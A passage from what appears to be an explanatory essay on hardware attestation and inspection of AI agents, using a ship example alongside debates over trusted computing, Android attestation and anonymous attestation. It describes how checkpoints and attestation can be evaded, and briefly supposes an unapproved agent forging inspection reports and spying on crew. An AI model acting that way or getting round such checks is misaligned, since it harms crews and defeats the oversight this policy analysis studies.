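| Compute accounting | A protected counter in a known chip | Nobody reads the counter in a device they do not know about |
| Memory challenge | A timing device close to the memory | It works only while an inspector's device is attached |
| Power measurement | A meter on the supply and a noticeable load | A laptop's load is tiny, and a drone runs on its own battery |
| Traffic taps | Control of every route in and out | The agent may need no outside traffic |
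| Registry or location check | A registered chip, and a connection for remote checks | Ordinary chips are exempt, and a disconnected one cannot reply |

The first three could still help with the ship's own workstation, because the inspector knows it exists. A tap on its cable could also record what the workstation exchanged with the sensors and the valve. None of these would reveal the laptop in the engineer's cabin. Somebody would have to search the ship to find it, and even then an encrypted disk could hide the model.

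An inspector with the device in hand can look inside for an AI chip. In *AI Verification*, a CSET report on arms control, Mittelsteadt (2021) recommends this as a quick first check of large drones and vehicles, which may need such chips to react fast enough, but warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. The Raspberry Pi trial supports this warning, because a 7-billion-parameter language model ran on that small computer.

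### Showing that no AI controls a function

Inspectors can avoid the search if they care about a particular function rather than every agent that might exist. Mittelsteadt proposes dividing a machine into *quarantine zones*, which stay secret, and *verification zones*, which inspectors may examine. The inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, then check whether a command from one could reach the protected function.

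In Mittelsteadt's example, inspectors check whether a military drone can fire without a human decision. The weapon-release system is a verification zone, while the operating system and fuel management stay secret. The inspectors trace where the release system gets its instructions. The drone fails if any can come from a quarantine zone, and passes if they can come only from an open part of the system under human control.

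The two kinds of zone can be physically separate, with no wire between them, or connected through a *verification checkpoint* that controls what passes. The checkpoint authenticates the source of each command and blocks any that the source isn't authorized to give. For example, it might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not a command to fire. The checkpoint's code can be short enough for an inspector to understand.

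On the ship, the verification zone could contain the cooling valve, its controller and the gateway that holds the controller's key. The workstation, the office computers and every laptop on board would be quarantine zones. The inspector would make four checks:

1. Only the cable from the gateway carries commands to the valve controller, and the controller has no working radio link.
2. The controller ignores a command that lacks a valid authentication code.
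3. The gateway runs the approved software and accepts valve commands only from the approved agent or an authorised engineer.
4. The seals on both cases are intact, and nobody has added another motor to the valve.

The maintenance agent may move the valve within its limits, so AI still has some control in this zone. The company could choose a stricter arrangement for the engine's emergency stop, with a switch wired directly to the engine and not connected to any computer. In both cases, the inspector needs to check a few cables and a short program rather than every computer on board.

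Mittelsteadt expects that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way. Forcing all commands through one checkpoint may also slow a machine down, and the holder could change the code as soon as the inspector leaves. To detect such changes, Mittelsteadt suggests storing a hash of the inspected code for comparison at the next visit, or fitting a device that regularly broadcasts a fresh hash. The ship cannot broadcast at sea, so it would have to rely on the gateway's own protected hardware and the seals.

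### Attestation as a condition of access

The owner of almost any resource could, like the valve's gateway, admit only agents whose quotes match a certified configuration. An agent without such a quote could still run, but it could not use that resource.

| Resource | Condition for an agent | How the laptop's agent could still have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment: the cooling valve | The gateway passes on commands only from an attested agent | It persuades an engineer to turn the valve by hand |
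| A network: the ship's sensor data | The network admits only attested machines | The engineer copies readings from a screen |
| An account: the spare-parts supplier | The supplier accepts automated orders only from attested agents | The engineer sends its order under their own name |

The first two conditions work without a link to shore, because the computers that check them are on board. The supplier's condition doesn't apply until the ship reaches port, but the laptop's agent couldn't place an order itself before then either.

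Unlike the valve controller, the supplier also serves people, so an unapproved agent can log in with the engineer's password and fill in the order form as a person would. To prevent this, the supplier would have to require hardware proof from its human customers too. One objection is that ordinary people would then need approved devices for everyday tasks.

The engineer could also send the laptop's valve settings through the approved workstation. If the workstation's software forwards any command a user types, the engineer can paste in the settings, and the gateway will receive them with a valid quote. The certifier therefore has to check that the workstation sends only commands that the approved agent produced. Even then, the engineer could describe a false fault to the approved agent and hope that it chose the setting the laptop had recommended.

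### Harms that need no access

Access conditions cannot prevent harm that the device and its user can complete by themselves. On the ship, the laptop's agent could forge a month of inspection reports, read the crew's private messages to identify who had complained about safety, or advise the crew to ignore a failing bearing. None of this requires access to the valve or the supplier's account. Elsewhere, an offline agent could write malicious software for someone to take away on a USB stick, or help plan an attack that people then carry out.

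Mittelsteadt's checkpoint has the same limit, because it can show that a person gave a command but not why. If a drone's operator approves every target an AI suggests, the inspectors will correctly find that a human controls the weapon. Recording how often the operator rejects suggestions might reveal this habit, but an operator who knew about the record could reject a few for show.

Access conditions also work only if someone other than the holder controls the resource. A person who builds a drone from ordinary motors and a small computer owns every part, so no gateway stands between the agent and the motors. Component makers could add one, but they would have to persuade customers to buy it when simpler parts are available. Limits built into the machinery, as in Gloria Z's example of a robot only strong enough to lift 5 kilograms, would restrict an agent without any attestation, but someone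 building a machine to do harm would choose a stronger motor.

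## Who may demand attestation, and the objections

A government could try to close these gaps by requiring every computer that runs an AI agent to attest to it. Such a law would cover the engineer's laptop, but also the laptops of people who use an agent to answer email or sort photographs. Private owners have better reasons to refuse than a shipping company, which has little ground to object when an inspector asks what software controls its engine. People were already arguing about those reasons when the first PCs with TPMs went on sale.

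### The dispute over trusted computing

In 2002, Microsoft, Intel and other companies were planning PCs that could prove to outsiders which software they were running, which the companies called "trusted computing". Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), he objected that such a PC would serve media and software companies instead of its owner. He expected programs to download new rules continually, and some functions to stop working if the owner blocked the downloads. An expiring licence for the ship's agent would work in much the same way.

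Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, was more concerned with the economics. A word processor could encrypt its files so that only approved programs could open them. A law firm with such files from a thousand clients would need each client's permission before switching to a rival product. A computer's owner could turn the feature off, but might lose access to those files and to online banking. Anderson also reported a defence by Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe, that some uses require protection from the owner, such as stopping people from altering a car's odometer before they sell it. The inspector's request is one of these uses, since the company might alter the agent and then vouch for it.

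In *Trusted Computing*, written for the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Schoen (2003) argued that attestation helps owners if the recipient shares their interests, for example by detecting a virus, but harms them if the recipient wants to dictate what software they run. When Microsoft's MSN website briefly refused other companies' browsers, users got in by making their browsers claim to be Microsoft's. Attestation would prevent this workaround. As a compromise, Schoen proposed *Owner Override*, which would let owners make their machines attest to any software they chose. It would require the owner's physical presence at the machine, so a virus could not use it.

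Owner Override would suit a private laptop, but it would make the ship's inspection worthless, because the company could run an altered agent and have the workstation report the approved one. Schoen accepted that the feature rules out uses in which someone has to trust a computer but distrusts its owner, and the inspector is in that position. No single chip design can satisfy both Schoen and the inspector, so a law or a contract has to settle who may demand an accurate report.

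A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2003) compared Owner Override with legal rules against misusing attestation and did not settle on either. A company can get around legal rules by disguising an anti-competitive demand as a security measure. Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies behind trusted computing had so far resisted the override.

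### What happened on phones

The worst predictions did not come true on PCs. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman concluded that TPMs were not dangerous for the time being, because the attempt to use them for attestation to media companies had failed. One reason may be that PCs vary so much. The developer who blogs as mjg59 points out that nobody can know which hashes are legitimate outside tightly controlled settings. By 2022, Stallman considered the threat real, because newer TPMs supported remote attestation and Android phones were already using a form of it.

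A phone maker installs the same software on many phones, which makes a list of approved versions practical. Android apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone runs an approved system. According to MacDonald (2026), Google has suggested to developers that apps using its features see 80% less unauthorised use. Google's figure does not show how many honest users the checks turn away.

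Some of those users run GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. It verifies its software at startup, as an approved system does, but lacks the certification that Play Integrity checks for. This has caused limited harm so far. ilSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche* reports the project's estimate that about 90% of banking apps work on it, including about a dozen that their developers changed specifically to allow it. Google's contactless payments do not work, but Punto Informatico's *GrapheneOS* lists alternatives in some countries, such as PayPal in Germany.

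Google proposed similar checks for websites in 2023 under the name Web Environment Integrity, and dropped the plan later that year. EFF's *WEI?* compared the plan to handcuffing every shopper to reduce shoplifting. In June 2026, Doctorow's *Google's new remote attestation scheme* attacked another attempt, an experimental version of Google's reCAPTCHA test that would let companies block people whose Android phones run without Google's software.

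### Who decides what counts as trusted

Hardware attestation also works with GrapheneOS, so the phone's chip is not what excludes it. Play Integrity's strictest check relies on Android's hardware attestation, which any app can also use directly. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains how an app's operator can accept GrapheneOS's keys alongside those of Google-approved systems. The project publishes a signed list of these keys for 21 devices, with a timestamp so that nobody can pass off an old list as current. Any bank can check and adopt these open reference values, but none has to, and a bank that relies on Google's verdict has little reason to do the extra work.

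In March 2026, the phone makers Volla and Murena and the developers of the iodé system backed an open-source alternative called UnifiedAttestation. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* reports that the members would check and certify one another's systems. GrapheneOS objected that phone companies would again be deciding which systems people may use. Hardwareluxx's *Android ohne Google* reports that GrapheneOS wants banks and public bodies to publish their security requirements, so that any system meeting them can obtain independent certification. By May, GrapheneOS was accusing both Google and Apple of using attestation to lock people into their products, according to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026). GrapheneOS competes with these companies and has an interest in the outcome, but its proposal would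 separate the sellers from the certifiers, as the ship's inspector is separate from the seller.

Patel applies this worry to AI in *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, arguing that if regulators required attestation, compliant AI systems could run only on certified chips. The newsletter cites little more than an online discussion, but the proposed TRACE standard gives the worry some support, because three of the four companies whose products its first version accepts also helped develop it.

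Chip vendors could also gain power over models. If an accelerator loads only signed weights, whoever holds the signing key decides which models run on it. A regulator could reduce both kinds of power by accepting any chip that meets published requirements and a signature from any of several certifiers. But each additional chip or certifier gives forgers another target, and the whole system is only as secure as the weakest one.

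### Attesting without identifying the device

Many people run an agent locally so that nobody can see what they do with it. A TPM's quote contains hashes, not conversations, but it can still reveal who is using the device. If a laptop used the same attestation key with a bank, a clinic and a political forum, the three could combine their records.

mjg59, in *A short introduction to TPMs*, describes an early remedy called a Privacy CA. The TPM creates a separate attestation key for each service, and an intermediary confirms that each key belongs to a genuine TPM. The services cannot link the keys, but the intermediary might. Anyone who broke into it could also forge attestations, which makes it an attractive target.

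*Direct anonymous attestation*, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, avoids this by using a zero-knowledge proof:

1. The chip creates a secret number. An issuer, such as the chip's vendor, checks that the chip is genuine and signs the secret without seeing it.
2. When a service asks for an attestation, the chip proves that it holds a secret with the issuer's signature. The service learns neither the secret nor the signature, so even the issuer could not recognise the chip.
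3. If the service needs to recognise returning devices, the chip also calculates a pseudonym from its secret and a number derived from the service's name.

The pseudonym is bᶠ mod p, the remainder when b to the power f is divided by a prime number p. Here f is the chip's secret and b is the service's number. In this example, p is 23:

| | Secret | Pseudonym at the supplier (b = 5) | Pseudonym at the bank (b = 7) |
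|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Chip B | 9 | 11 | 15 |

The supplier recognises chip A as number 8 on every visit, but neither company can tell that the supplier's 8 is the bank's 4. Anyone could work out the secret by trial and error with numbers this small, but no practical method is known for numbers hundreds of digits long.

Revocation depends on what went wrong. If someone extracts chip A's secret and it becomes public, every service can calculate the matching pseudonym and refuse it. If chip A's owner merely abuses the supplier's service, the supplier can block number 8 but cannot warn the bank. EPID, a later Intel scheme, lets a service warn others by publishing a signature from the abusive chip. Every other chip then has to prove that it did not make that signature.

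Anonymity makes stolen secrets harder to notice. If services do not ask for pseudonyms, a thief can use one undiscovered secret on thousands of machines, and each will look like a different genuine chip. Anonymity also does not hide an unusual configuration. If someone has trained an adapter on their own diary, the adapter's hash probably identifies them wherever it appears.

To help with this, the laptop can send its full list of measurements to a verifier chosen by the owner, and the verifier tells the service only that the agent passed. However, an owner with something to hide would choose a lenient verifier, so the service also has to approve the choice. None of this suits the ship, where the inspector has to identify one particular workstation.

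### Guardrails and surveillance

Attestation could also reduce monitoring. A cloud provider enforces its rules by scanning what people write. Gloria Z suggests enforcing them inside the software instead, by making every run of a model pass through filters and access controls. The user's computer would attest that these were running, and the conversation would never leave the machine. IFP, a US think tank, similarly argues that hardware checks could save governments from having to choose between ignoring misuse and overseeing AI intrusively. Like Needham, IFP uses the example of the odometer. Used-car buyers had reason to distrust sellers until odometers could prove how far a car had been driven, and IFP expects AI developers to gain trust in a similar way.

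The argument is sound for a filter that only blocks messages. But a filter that also sends copies of suspicious messages to the police would produce an equally valid attestation, because attestation only identifies the program. Suppose such a filter wrongly flagged 11% of safe messages, as Llama Guard did in one test. Someone who sent their agent 1,000 harmless messages would have about 110 of them reported to the police, whereas with a filter that only blocked messages, the same mistakes would be annoying but private.

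The rules can also change after people depend on them. Anderson expected remote deletion to begin with child-abuse images, then spread to documents in libel cases and then to political dissent. Current proposals for AI chips would supply much of the technology needed for this kind of expansion. IFP's list of uses includes private evaluation, but also location checks and licences for large training runs, and updates could change the rules on the chip.

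One safeguard is to publish the filter's code and include its rules in the measurement. Outsiders could then detect any change and examine the new version. Owners would also need the right to refuse a new version without losing the use of their agent. But a filter for a newly discovered danger would then not reach the people who refused it.

### The cost to small developers and open models

Anderson feared that certification would shut out free software. Anyone could still modify a certified version of Linux, but the modified version would need its own certificate, and the planned assessment was "expensive enough to keep out the free software community". Open-weight models have the same problem, because a hobbyist who adjusts a certified model's weights loses the certificate.

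Repeating the tests may be cheap. If 3,000 trials take a minute each on a server that costs $3 an hour, the computing costs $150. The simulator, the paperwork and the certifier's time would cost far more. If these came to $50,000, a developer with ten customers would have to recover $5,000 from each, while one with 10,000 customers would have to recover $5 from each.

An advantage of open models is that any laboratory can test the published file without the developer's cooperation, and everyone who uses that file can rely on the result. These tests do not cover private modifications. A regulator could require certificates only for agents that control something dangerous, although customers might still demand them for other agents.

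Requiring developers to identify themselves adds another burden. The European Pirate Party (2026) says that Google's plan to register Android developers would shut out community app collections such as F-Droid and put anonymous developers at risk.

### Three claimants in three settings

The strength of each objection depends on who demands the attestation and what the device controls. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above.

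| Who asks | Private laptop | Ship | Weapon or power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Strong: it can reveal a virus or an altered agent | Strong: the company needs to know what its crew and suppliers installed | Strong: the operator is responsible for failures |
| The operator of a service | Weak for reading a website, moderate for moving money | Strong for an insurer, but only about the maintenance agent | Strong for a grid operator, about commands that affect the grid |
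| The state | Weak: it would open private activity to inspection | Strong for equipment that affects safety | Strongest, but only for the dangerous function |

Some critics accept some of the strong cases for attestation. Schoen's proposal lets a company check the computers it owns, whatever its employees prefer. EFF opposes attestation on the web but suggests that it might suit voting machines, or human-rights workers who want a trusted expert to check their devices for spyware. In *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, Stallman accepts signature checks that the user fully controls but rejects remote attestation altogether.

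Whether a service may demand attestation from a private laptop depends partly on whether the owner can go elsewhere. Someone whose bank rejects their laptop can look for another bank, but they can't choose another government. Waag, a Dutch research organisation, therefore objects to the recommendation of Google's attestation in the EU's technical framework for digital identity wallets. The framework doesn't require Google's attestation, but people with other systems could still lose a way to log in to public services.

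The state's case for checking every private laptop also has a practical weakness. Someone planning harm would use a computer that does not attest, and inspectors have no good way to find it if it stays offline, so the burden would fall mainly on people who obey the law. The engineer's laptop counts as private even at sea, so an inspector should need specific grounds before demanding to examine it, such as signs that it sent commands to the engine.

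The ship's workstation is different because its failure could endanger the crew and other vessels, and governments already inspect ships for safety. At a power plant, the same reasoning applies to the control system but not the office computers. A weapon's owner is usually a state, so the outsider asking for attestation is likely to be a rival state. The rival may have the most to lose from an unapproved agent, but it has no right to attestation unless a treaty grants it.
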